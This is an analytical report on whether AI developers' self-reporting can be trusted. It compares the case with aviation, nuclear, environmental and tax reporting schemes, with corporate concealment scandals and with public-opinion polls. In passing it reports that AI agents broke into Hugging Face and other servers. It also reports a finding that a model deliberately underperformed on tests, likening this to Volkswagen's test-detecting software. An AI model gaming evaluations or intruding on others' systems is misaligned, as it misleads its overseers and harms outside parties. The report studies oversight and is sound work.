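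The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports. NASA employs aviation experts but has no power to discipline pilots. Its staff remove identifying details from each report and return a dated slip to the pilot as proof of filing. The FAA has bound itself not to use the reports to punish people, unless they concern an accident or a crime.

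Pilots who file a report within ten days are also protected from penalties. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have had another in the previous five years. These limits prevent deliberate offenders from escaping punishment by confessing.

In the formula, r and D are both close to zero because nobody outside NASA learns who filed the report, so even a small chance of detection makes reporting worthwhile. The chance is often not small, since an air traffic controller may have watched the aircraft leave its assigned altitude. NASA has received more than two million reports. It puts anonymised versions in a public database and sends out alerts about hazards.

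NASA's aviation reporting scheme is strong evidence that confidentiality and leniency produce reports, but weaker evidence that the reports made flying safer, because aircraft, training and warning systems improved over the same decades. NASA also cautions against using the number of reports to estimate how often something happens, since reporting is voluntary. The reports come from individuals, who can describe their own mistakes without deciding anything on behalf of an airline. The scheme was built for learning, and the confidentiality that encourages reports also prevents passengers from using the database to find out which airlines are careless.

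### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which began work that December. They had realised that an accident at the worst-run plant could close all the others. Joseph Rees took the title of his 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, from this predicament.

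The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant roughly every two years rather than relying on the owner's own account. The team, which includes experienced staff from other plants, spends about two weeks watching people work and reading records, then grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grade from the public but tells the other companies' chief executives. A poor grade therefore embarrasses the head of the plant in front of peers who understand what it means, and it can also raise the plant's insurance costs. INPO separately collects reports of equipment failures and near misses and circulates the lessons to every operator.

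Plants did become more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and stationed its own inspectors at every plant.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that peer pressure from INPO needed the backing of a regulator willing to close a plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management repeatedly, with little result. In 1987 the commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room, and it ordered the plant to shut down. After the shutdown, INPO's criticism, in a blunt letter to the company, finally helped to force out its leaders.

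President Trump's hope that AI companies will police each other is therefore plausible in principle. But INPO's evaluators can inspect a rival's plant, while the Joint Commitment, as reported, gives developers no such access to one another. American electricity companies in the 1980s were mostly regional monopolies, so they lost few customers by showing a competitor how they worked. An AI developer that opened its laboratory to a rival could reveal its most valuable secrets.

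### The EPA's discount for confession

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered something close to Kaplow and Shavell's bargain since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds its own violation and reports it within 21 days can avoid all of the "gravity-based" fine, the part that reflects how serious the violation was. The company must normally correct the problem within 60 days. A company that found the violation without a systematic programme of self-inspection can still have this part of the fine reduced by 75%.

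The EPA can still recover any money that the company saved by breaking the rule, so a planned violation should not be profitable. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. It also excludes violations that the company discovered through legally required monitoring, so it addresses the incentive to remain ignorant by rewarding companies for looking harder than they have to.

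In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), a study of how the policy worked, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. The formula predicts this if an inspector's visit raises a manager's estimate of p. Facilities were also more likely to report themselves if they received immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed.

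Facilities may report their own violations because they are making a real effort to comply, or just to keep inspectors away. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted their attention away from facilities that had reported themselves. Those facilities later improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seems to have been justified. Some may have been planning to improve anyway, since managers who have decided to clean up have less reason to fear reporting their violations.

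In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), however, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA detected itself. They found that the typical disclosure concerned a relatively minor matter, such as a failure to file or keep records. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a factory may report missing paperwork, run better afterwards and still not report a serious leak. Similarly, an AI regulator that received many reports of small incidents could not safely conclude that organisations were also reporting the large ones.

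### Danish taxpayers with and without a second record

The clearest evidence on detection comes from tax returns. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analyses an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately left the rest unaudited. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

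Employers and workers both report salaries to the tax authority, but for other income, such as much of what the self-employed earn, the authority has only the taxpayer's word. According to the working paper *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that third parties such as employers also reported, but on 37% of the income that only they reported.

In Denmark, third parties also reported about 95% of all income, so overall evasion was only about 2%. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) summarises the researchers' conclusion that evasion is low mainly because third-party reports make cheating difficult, and less because taxpayers are morally reluctant to cheat. The 2% figure alone could therefore be mistaken for evidence that Danes are very honest taxpayers.

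The two kinds of income differ in other ways, and the people who earn them may differ too, so the second record might not explain the whole gap. The randomised parts of the experiment test the effect of detection more directly. Kleven and colleagues found that people the authority had audited later declared substantially more self-reported income, which suggests that being audited made them think detection was more likely. Threatening letters also had an effect, which was larger when the letter gave a higher probability of an audit. The audits can't have found all the hidden income, so the true rate of evasion on self-reported income was probably above 37%.

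Employers send the tax authority salary figures they already have, without examining whether workers are honest. This is enough to make a false salary declaration nearly pointless. AI companies' test scores are more like self-employed income, because usually nobody else has a copy of the results.

### Which of these conditions hold for frontier developers?

In all four systems, someone other than the person reporting might find out the truth. Controllers watch aircraft on radar, government inspectors work at nuclear plants, the EPA visits factories and Danish employers file their own figures. Frontier developers face this risk only in some cases. A victim with good logs can catch an AI agent, as Hugging Face did, and researchers can test a model once it is on sale. Employees are the most likely to reveal what happened in tests and internal use. The EU's AI Office can demand evidence, but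 someone there has to suspect a problem first.

The four systems also deal mostly in facts that two competent people would describe the same way, such as whether an aircraft was at the wrong altitude or what someone's salary is. INPO's grades require more judgement, but they come from outsiders who have seen many plants. An AI agent's break-in to someone else's server is nearly as clear as a wrong altitude. Whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability is much less clear, since the same answers gave Larch a score of either 45% or 60%. Developers' incident reports should therefore be more credible than their conclusions about capability, at least where the developer could expect someone else to notice the incident.

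Pilots and factory owners know in advance what leniency they will get for reporting their own violations, but California's law sets no reduced penalty for AI developers that do the same. The state does exempt incident reports from its public records law, which should reduce the reputational harm of reporting. But after California's lawsuit against OpenAI, lawyers at other developers may well advise them to write shorter reports. A safe harbour like the one GovAI recommends would help if it excluded reckless conduct and required developers to fix the problems they report, as the aviation and environmental schemes do in different ways.

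NASA's other advantage is that there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so an anonymous report could have come from almost any of them. Only six companies signed the Joint Commitment, so an engineer at one of them who read an anonymous report of an unusual failure in a very large training run could probably guess which rival had written it. A regulator could keep such reports secret to protect the companies, but the public would then have to trust the regulator's account of them.

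## How did self-reporting fail in other industries?

Self-reporting has both succeeded and failed in other industries. Volkswagen, Boeing, the Japanese utility TEPCO, the American chemical industry and the robotaxi company Cruise all published or filed accounts of themselves that were false, incomplete or flattering. These accounts got past the existing checks in five different ways. In four of the five cases, regulators could keep the products off the market, a power that no American AI law in force gives officials.

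### Volkswagen and the car that recognised its test

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the United States, it must send test results to the EPA showing that the exhaust meets pollution limits. From 2009 to 2015, the Volkswagen group reported that its diesel cars met the limit on nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs. About 585,000 of those cars met it only in the laboratory. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, signed in January 2017, Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised the official test from its published pattern of speeds. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but turned them down on the road, where the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the limit.

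The emissions figures Volkswagen submitted were real measurements. An official who repeated the company's test would have got the same results, and so could not have discovered the cheating that way.

People inside Volkswagen knew from the start that its software was designed to cheat emissions tests. In autumn 2006, some engineers objected to the head of engine development, who told them to carry on and, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving cars in test mode on the road, straining the exhaust system. When they explained this to two senior managers, both told them to destroy the document they had used. The engineers then made the software better at recognising laboratory tests by having it check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody turns it during a test. Volkswagen installed the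 new version in cars already on the road and told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve the cars.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment that measured their emissions. They did the study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. The two Volkswagens emitted up to about 40 times the limit, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it.

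From early 2014, California's Air Resources Board spent seventeen months trying to get an explanation from Volkswagen for its cars' emissions. The board ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions. After an internal presentation set out how large the fines could be, Volkswagen's staff answered with false technical reasons. The board finally threatened to refuse approval for the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, an employee ignored the script managers had approved for a meeting with the board and revealed that the cars treated their exhaust differently on the road than in tests. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating two weeks later.

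Even then Volkswagen continued to deny part of the problem. In March 2015 its subsidiary Audi had told California's regulator that Audi's larger engines were not affected. The regulator already suspected the group, but it took Audi's word and approved the engines the next day. Volkswagen repeated the denial in November, and Audi withdrew it seventeen days later.

### Boeing's employees who worked for the regulator

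An airliner has too many parts for officials to examine each one, so the FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. It relied partly on these checks when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. Boeing didn't classify it as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny, and most pilots didn't know it existed. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed and killed all 189 people on board. In March 2019, the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing all 157 people on board.

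The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA failed to tell it important facts. In 2013, one of them agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, which would avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training. In 2016, one raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both of which contributed to the crashes. Those concerns didn't lead to adequate changes or reach the FAA.

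Boeing also had a worrying test result. One of its own pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had called the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. The committee's staff thought it inexcusable that Boeing kept this from the FAA, but they acknowledged that no rule required Boeing to share it. In a separate agreement with the Justice Department in 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. (A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.)

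FAA managers sometimes overruled their technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft internal survey from 2020, 49% of the FAA employees who responded believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason colleagues didn't report them.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote this account, and Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the rules. The staff replied that if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months, the rules are at fault. Delegation alone doesn't explain the failure, because the FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer. Delegation seems to have failed when those employees came under commercial pressure and the officials above them were no longer willing to overrule the company.

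A smaller omission may also have contributed to the deaths in the Lion Air crash. The day before, another crew on the same aircraft had the same fault and survived because a third pilot in the cockpit told them which switches to use. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew didn't have the information most likely to help them.

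### TEPCO and the cracks that appeared only in English

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) inspected its own reactors, often using staff from General Electric (GE), and had to report serious defects to the Japanese government. TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified (16 cases)* describes how inspectors repeatedly found cracks in the shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor core. The Japanese versions of their reports left out the cracks, though the English versions mentioned them.

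Staff went further when they expected visitors. At one Fukushima reactor, they repaired a cracked pipe with four clamps, then painted the clamps black to hide them. At another, when government inspectors came in 1998 after an anonymous tip about cracks, TEPCO deleted the cracks from a report and hid them with a metal plate. In TEPCO's *Interim Findings of the Investigation Team*, five outside lawyers confirmed that someone had also cheated on official tests, as Volkswagen did, but by a cruder method. They had pumped air into a reactor's containment vessel during leak tests in 1991 and 1992 to make the measured leak rate look lower.

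The government learned of the falsified records from a GE inspector named Sugaoka, who wrote to it in July 2000 and gave his real name and address. According to TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events*, officials telephoned the company the next day and asked it to verify the report. TEPCO could not confirm the problem, and an official inspection that September did not find it either. Modern Power Systems' *GE's involvement* cites sources who said TEPCO had by then destroyed the records and repaired the equipment. In December officials sent TEPCO the inspector's documents with his signature on them, according to unnamed sources in The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002).

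Letters went back and forth for more than a year. The investigation advanced when the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, the new regulator, asked GE what it knew. GE had its own records, and in May 2002 it told TEPCO about 24 more suspicious cases. On 29 August 2002, almost 26 months after the inspector's letter, the agency published a list of 29 cases.

Accounts of what happened to him differ. Reuters Events' *Tokyo Electric Power has a history of mismanagement and serious safety lapses* states that he lost his job and the industry shut him out. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Govt Agency Proposes “Defects Standards” and Citizens Against the Plan*, from an anti-nuclear campaign group, states that he had already been laid off for another reason. Either way, an inspector at another plant would have learned that the government might pass on his name too.

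Japan's nuclear regulator was poorly placed to press plant operators harder. It sat inside the agency responsible for the country's energy supply, which needed the reactors running, according to IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, a commission of inquiry concluded that the regulator had effectively let the plant's operator, TEPCO, regulate itself, as Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports.

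TEPCO's explanation of its own conduct describes a trap that honest people could fall into. According to TEPCO's *Motives and Background to Problems with Maintenance Work at Nuclear Power Plants*, the maintenance staff cared most about restarting reactors on time. The rules held old equipment to the standards set when it was new, and didn't make clear which problems the company had to report. Approval for an unfamiliar repair could take a long time. Staff who were confident they understood nuclear power best came to believe they could stay silent about any defect that didn't threaten safety. They then had to falsify dates and older records to keep their story consistent.

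Nuke Info Tokyo acknowledges that many Western countries had rules that let reactors keep running with small cracks, although it opposed such rules for Japan. Japanese companies and officials had thought the public would not accept such rules. A standard that treats every defect as intolerable may therefore have encouraged concealment. Karnofsky saw a similar effect in Anthropic's old promise to pause.

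But the staff's confidence in their own judgement was also the problem. TEPCO said in its *Report on the Investigation into Inspection and Maintenance Problems* (2002) that none of the 16 cases it admitted had affected safety. Four days earlier, the regulator had published preliminary findings that six of the 29 suspected cases might have breached technical requirements. TEPCO's investigation was also far from complete. The company later admitted to nearly 200 falsifications between 1977 and 2002, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*.

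### The chemical industry's promise to improve

In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the main trade association of American chemical manufacturers launched Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Members adopted codes of practice, such as those on preventing pollution and accidents, and reported their own progress to the association. For more than a decade the programme did not require outside audits of those reports, and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for breaking the codes.

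Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, could truthfully report that they were releasing fewer toxic chemicals. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme was the reason by comparing members with other chemical companies over the decade from 1987. It used the emissions that each plant reported to the EPA, weighted by toxicity and adjusted for the plant's size and type. Companies outside the programme had been reducing their emissions too, and members improved no faster than they did, or even more slowly on some estimates.

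This case differs from the others because nobody needs to have lied. A reader who sees that members' emissions have fallen will naturally credit the programme, and can discover the mistake only by looking at companies that didn't join. King and Lenox also found that dirtier companies were more likely to be members, so a customer or neighbour could learn little from membership about whether a plant was clean. Companies with a bad record had the most to gain from the association's good name, and had to do little to use it.

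Later research gives a more mixed picture. Two studies published by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger in 2013 tried to correct for the kinds of company that join. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two thirds. One plausible explanation is that self-regulation works better on dangers that threaten the company itself. An explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours, who may never notice it.

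Companies supply all these pollution figures to the EPA themselves, and often estimate them. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared such figures with readings from government air monitors and found that the monitors didn't always detect the large reductions companies reported. King and Lenox's comparison is still informative if members and non-members exaggerated about equally, but nobody can be sure that they did.

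### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise told journalists about the human driver and the braking, and showed some of them a video that ended before the dragging. It also left the dragging out of its first written report to the federal road safety agency. At meetings with officials the next day, Cruise's staff tried to play a longer video but did not mention the dragging themselves.

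Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. Staff had meant to rely on the video to show it, but poor internet connections interrupted the video at some of the meetings. The lawyers blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to mislead anyone. Cruise paid for the investigation, so that last finding deserves some caution, but the lawyers don't seem to have held back much, given how damaging the rest of the report was.

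California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. It received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise said it had shown the department the full video the day after the accident. The dispute shows that a written statement is better evidence than a video call, because anyone can later check what the statement left out.

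The federal safety agency fined Cruise $1.5 million and a state regulator fined it $112,500. Cruise also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report. These fines totalled about $2.1 million, far less than the company lost when it had to take its cars off the road.

Cruise could defend most of its individual sentences, as could Larch, the invented developer whose system card did not mention refusals. The human driver had caused the first collision, and the Cruise car had braked. But Cruise left out what happened next, and that omission changed what the accident appeared to show about its software.

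### Why the checks failed

| Case | How long the gap lasted | What exposed it | What the overseer lacked | What happened to internal warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | About six years of sales | Road tests by a university, then an employee | A routine test on the road | Managers overruled engineers in 2006 and again in 2013 |
| Boeing | Two years from approval to grounding | Two crashes | Its own view of the design details | One concern stayed inside Boeing and changed little |
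| TEPCO | Up to 25 years | A contractor's inspector and GE's records | Distance from the industry | Officials passed the inspector's name to TEPCO |
| Responsible Care | Roughly a decade | Academics who compared members with non-members | Outside audits and a credible threat of expulsion | None known |
| Cruise | 11 days for one regulator, three weeks for the public | The car's own video | Its own copy of the video | None known to have reached a regulator |

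These problems came to light only when someone found evidence outside the reports that companies sent to officials, such as a measurement on the road, a flight recorder or a contractor's files. TEPCO's reports in two languages are the clearest example. Japanese officials could have compared the two versions years earlier if they had asked GE for its copies. Danish tax inspectors routinely make this kind of comparison.

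Fines seem to have been a minor consideration for most of these organisations. Volkswagen's engineers could not build a diesel engine that met the American limit and would still sell, so an honest report would have ended the project. TEPCO's staff feared a delayed restart, and Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of extra training. The formula for confession should count these losses, along with any damage to reputation, as consequences of honesty. Volkswagen eventually agreed to $4.3 billion in American penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, on top of about $11 billion for customers and the environment. If its managers had expected a $1 billion profit from American diesel sales and cared only about the average outcome, even these combined losses would have deterred them only if they put the chance of exposure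 above about 7%.

Once regulators suspected a problem, their ability to investigate and act made a large difference. California's Air Resources Board could test cars itself, had engineers who recognised a poor explanation, and could keep the next year's models off the market. Even so, it took seventeen months to get an answer. Japanese officials had a signed letter from an eyewitness but began by asking the company whether the letter was true. The FAA had the legal power to reject Boeing's design but had handed much of the detailed work back to Boeing.

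In all the cases except Responsible Care, people inside the company clearly knew the important facts. Their warnings achieved little when they went to managers who would have had to delay or abandon a project. The two warnings that worked, from Volkswagen's employee in 2015 and TEPCO's inspector in 2000, went to a government, although the inspector's nearly failed.

### Which of these weaknesses does frontier AI share?

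Volkswagen's engineers spent years developing software that could recognise an emissions test. An AI model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on tests, so a developer could honestly publish a result that its model had distorted. Repeating the same test would not help, just as it would not have helped the EPA. The equivalent of measuring a car's emissions on the road would be to study how the model behaves in ordinary use, but the developer holds most of the records of that use.

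The commercial pressures are similar too. When OpenAI employees raised worries about monitoring, executives reportedly pointed to release dates, much as TEPCO's staff worried about reactor restart dates. AI developers in the United States have more freedom than Boeing had. The FAA set the standards that Boeing's employees applied, whereas California lets a developer write its own safety framework and judge whether its models comply with it.

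Frontier AI lacks an agreed measure of safety, which makes false reports harder to prove. Nitrogen oxide emissions are measured in grams per mile, so a judge can compare them with the legal limit. Experts can disagree even in nuclear engineering. The Japan Times reported that the regulator saw no problem in 14 of TEPCO's 29 suspected false reports, because TEPCO and GE had held different technical views. A much larger share of disputes about AI would probably turn out to be technical disagreements. Companies could use this uncertainty to hide false reports, but critics could also mistake an honest difference of opinion for a lie.

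Because there are few AI developers, they are easier to inspect than chemical plants, but it is harder to test whether their commitments work. A regulator could station a few experts at each of the six companies that signed the Joint Commitment, which would be impossible with thousands of chemical plants. But King and Lenox needed a large number of plants to find out whether Responsible Care worked. Comparing six AI companies statistically with a handful of others that differ in size, country and products would reveal little. If all the leading developers make the same promise, there may be no similar companies left to compare them with.

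AI also changes much faster than engines or reactors. The university's road tests were still useful seventeen months later because Volkswagen was selling much the same cars. An AI developer would probably have replaced its model by then, and could say the criticism applied to an old product. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. But speed also makes some deceptions harder. Volkswagen needed only one piece of software for years of sales, while a developer hiding a persistent danger would have to mislead people again with each new model, and each release would give another employee a reason to object.

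### Are these cases typical?

Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", given the record of that approach in other industries. Defenders of self-reporting can fairly reply that this record consists largely of scandals, which people remember because they are unusual. Carmakers file honest test results every year with little public attention, and few people remember that the BMW in the West Virginia study broadly matched its paperwork. All five cases here are well known because something went wrong, so they can show how self-reporting fails but not how often.

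This objection is correct, and it means that the Volkswagen and Boeing cases can't show that most companies lie. It doesn't show that most companies are honest, though, because successful deceptions are also missing from the record. Among 10,000 reports, there would be 20 scandals if 1% were false and outsiders exposed a fifth of those, or if 10% were false and outsiders exposed only one in fifty. The number of scandals alone is therefore not enough to work out how many reports are false. TEPCO, for example, first admitted to 16 cases, then to nearly 200 after it looked again.

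Samples that weren't chosen because of a scandal give better estimates. The random audits of Danish taxpayers, for example, found widespread evasion only where nobody else had reported the income. King and Lenox studied companies across the whole industry and found disappointing but not scandalous results. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used the extra frauds that then came to light to estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected, and that in an average year about one in ten large American public companies is committing securities fraud.

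Together, these studies suggest that most organisations report honestly most of the time, but that the dishonest minority is considerably larger than the scandals indicate. How much that minority matters depends on the harm it can do. A tax authority can tolerate a few dishonest returns because each one costs little. But 346 people died on the two Boeing flights, and the honest certification of other aircraft did not protect them. If frontier AI can cause accidents on that scale or larger, even a low rate of false reports might justify expensive checks, although a defender of self-reporting could fairly ask for evidence that the checks would catch false reports.

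Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI. To make one, someone would have to pick published test results at random, get the raw data from the developers and repeat the tests, including those that critics had no reason to doubt.

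## Does self-reporting make the public trust AI companies?

Most Americans distrust the people in charge of AI companies, but no poll shows whether the companies' reports have increased or reduced that distrust. Nobody knows what share of those reports are false. Experiments on other organisations suggest that confessing to a failure damages trust less than getting caught. They also suggest that people can gain trust they haven't earned by choosing their words well.

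### What the polls measure

When Quinnipiac University asked Americans how much trust they had in the leaders of AI companies, 3% answered "a lot", 21% "some", 29% "not so much" and 45% "none at all", according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) adds that the university polled 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. The companies signed the Joint Commitment two days later, so the poll can't show whether their promise to work with outside auditors affected public trust.

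Other pollsters worded their questions differently and got similar answers. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over the four days ending 20 September. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reports that 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. In November the Pew Research Center asked about confidence in various groups to act in the public's interest. Ludwig (2026), in *Key finding*, reports 33% for tech leaders, the lowest of any group in the survey. That is nine points above the 24% in Quinnipiac's poll who had at least some trust, but "tech leaders" is a wider group than the heads of AI companies, so the gap doesn't show that trust has recovered.

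YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question about major AI companies from 13 November, asks people to judge trustworthiness, so it records only their impressions. It counts answers equally whether or not people have read any system cards. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) comes closer to self-reporting, because it asked whether people agreed that AI companies are "upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products". But people can also answer that without having seen a company's report.

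To isolate the effect of self-reporting, a pollster would have to show real reports to a random half of the sample and compare trust between the two halves. Comparing polls over time works poorly because in 2026 the reports and the bad news often came out together. A person who lost trust in OpenAI in July may have been reacting to the break-in at Hugging Face, to OpenAI's account of it, or to neither.

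The timing of one survey rules out the simple explanation that the summer's admissions caused the public's unease. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 65% of adults in February and March thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In June and July the share was 68%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The second round of interviews, with 1,320 people, ended two days before OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

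*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In advanced economies, 39% of people were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging ones. Across all the countries, 83% said they would be more willing to trust a system with assurances such as human oversight or independent checks. This is encouraging for supporters of audits, but KPMG sells that kind of assurance, and people are not very good at predicting what would change their minds.

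### The answer depends on the choices

A large majority of Americans seem to want outsiders to check AI companies, but the size of that majority depends on the other options a poll offers. Quinnipiac asked whether people supported or opposed a single proposal. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked the same about several rules, one at a time. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) that asked who should test AI systems before release. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) made people pick one kind of institution. A CNBC poll of young adults, described by Euronews (2026), asked who should set the rules.

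| Survey | Who answered | The question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 US adults, September 2026 | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | Do you support each of these rules? | 89% support publishing companies' safety test results; 89% support independent review before release |
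| Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | Who should test AI systems for safety? | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Euronews | About 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, August 2026 | Who should set the rules for AI? | 36% chose an independent expert body |
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March and April 2025 | Whom would you trust most to manage and operate advanced AI? | "None of the above" was the most popular answer |

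The most revealing results are from Verasight's poll, in which 89% of respondents favoured publishing test results, a form of self-reporting, and 89% favoured independent review. Respondents didn't have to choose between the two, so the poll doesn't show which they would keep if they could have only one.

Gallup's percentages add up to more than 100, so people could evidently pick more than one tester. The 37% who picked companies may well have wanted experts to test the systems too. The same survey shows some support for industry self-policing, because 53% wanted companies to write a shared set of rules, nearly as many as the 54% who wanted the government to write them. Only 16% thought each company should be allowed to write its own rules, which is roughly what California's law lets developers do with their safety frameworks.

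The word "independent" probably accounts for some of the enthusiasm, because it doesn't name anyone people might dislike. The named alternatives are less popular. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and that few thought either party would handle it better. Sargent and colleagues count "none of the above" as no opinion, but some people may have picked it because they distrusted every institution on the list.

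Question wording can't fully explain these results, however. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of about 1,000 likely voters, found that a majority preferred binding oversight under each of several framings. The institute favours regulation, but its result agrees with those of pollsters with no obvious stake. The polls are good evidence that Americans don't want companies to be the only judges of their own safety, but they don't show clearly who else Americans would accept in that role.

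### Does it help to confess first?

Psychologists use the term "stealing thunder" for revealing damaging facts about oneself before somebody else does. The research began with mock trials. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993), Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle gave 257 students one of three versions of a criminal case. One version left out a damaging fact about the defendant, in another the prosecutor revealed it, and in the third the defence lawyer revealed it before the prosecutor did. The fact hurt the defendant less when the defence lawyer revealed it first, apparently because the students then found the lawyer more credible. A second experiment, based on a civil case, gave the same result.

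In *Stealing Thunder* (2005), Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found that people rated an organisation as more credible when it broke the news of its own crisis than when another party did. People who found the organisation more credible also thought the crisis less severe. In *Softening the Blow* (2014), Bob Fennis and Wolfgang Stroebe found that confession helped companies with a poor reputation more than those with a good one. Self-reporting might therefore be especially helpful to AI companies, whose leaders start with little public trust.

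The effect can disappear, though, when people are told that the confession is a tactic. Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams ran another mock trial, in *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (2003), in which the opposing lawyer said this to jurors about the defence. Jurors then gave the defence no benefit for confessing. AI companies have plenty of critics who make similar arguments. The security expert Marcus Hutchins, for example, called OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face a PR announcement.

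OpenAI's disclosure came after Hugging Face had already announced the attack. In July, however, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins that nobody else had made public. The experiments suggest that people would have trusted Anthropic less if a newspaper had found the break-ins first. But most of the experiments compare a confession with exposure by someone else, so they don't suggest that Anthropic ended up with more trust than if it had said nothing and never been caught.

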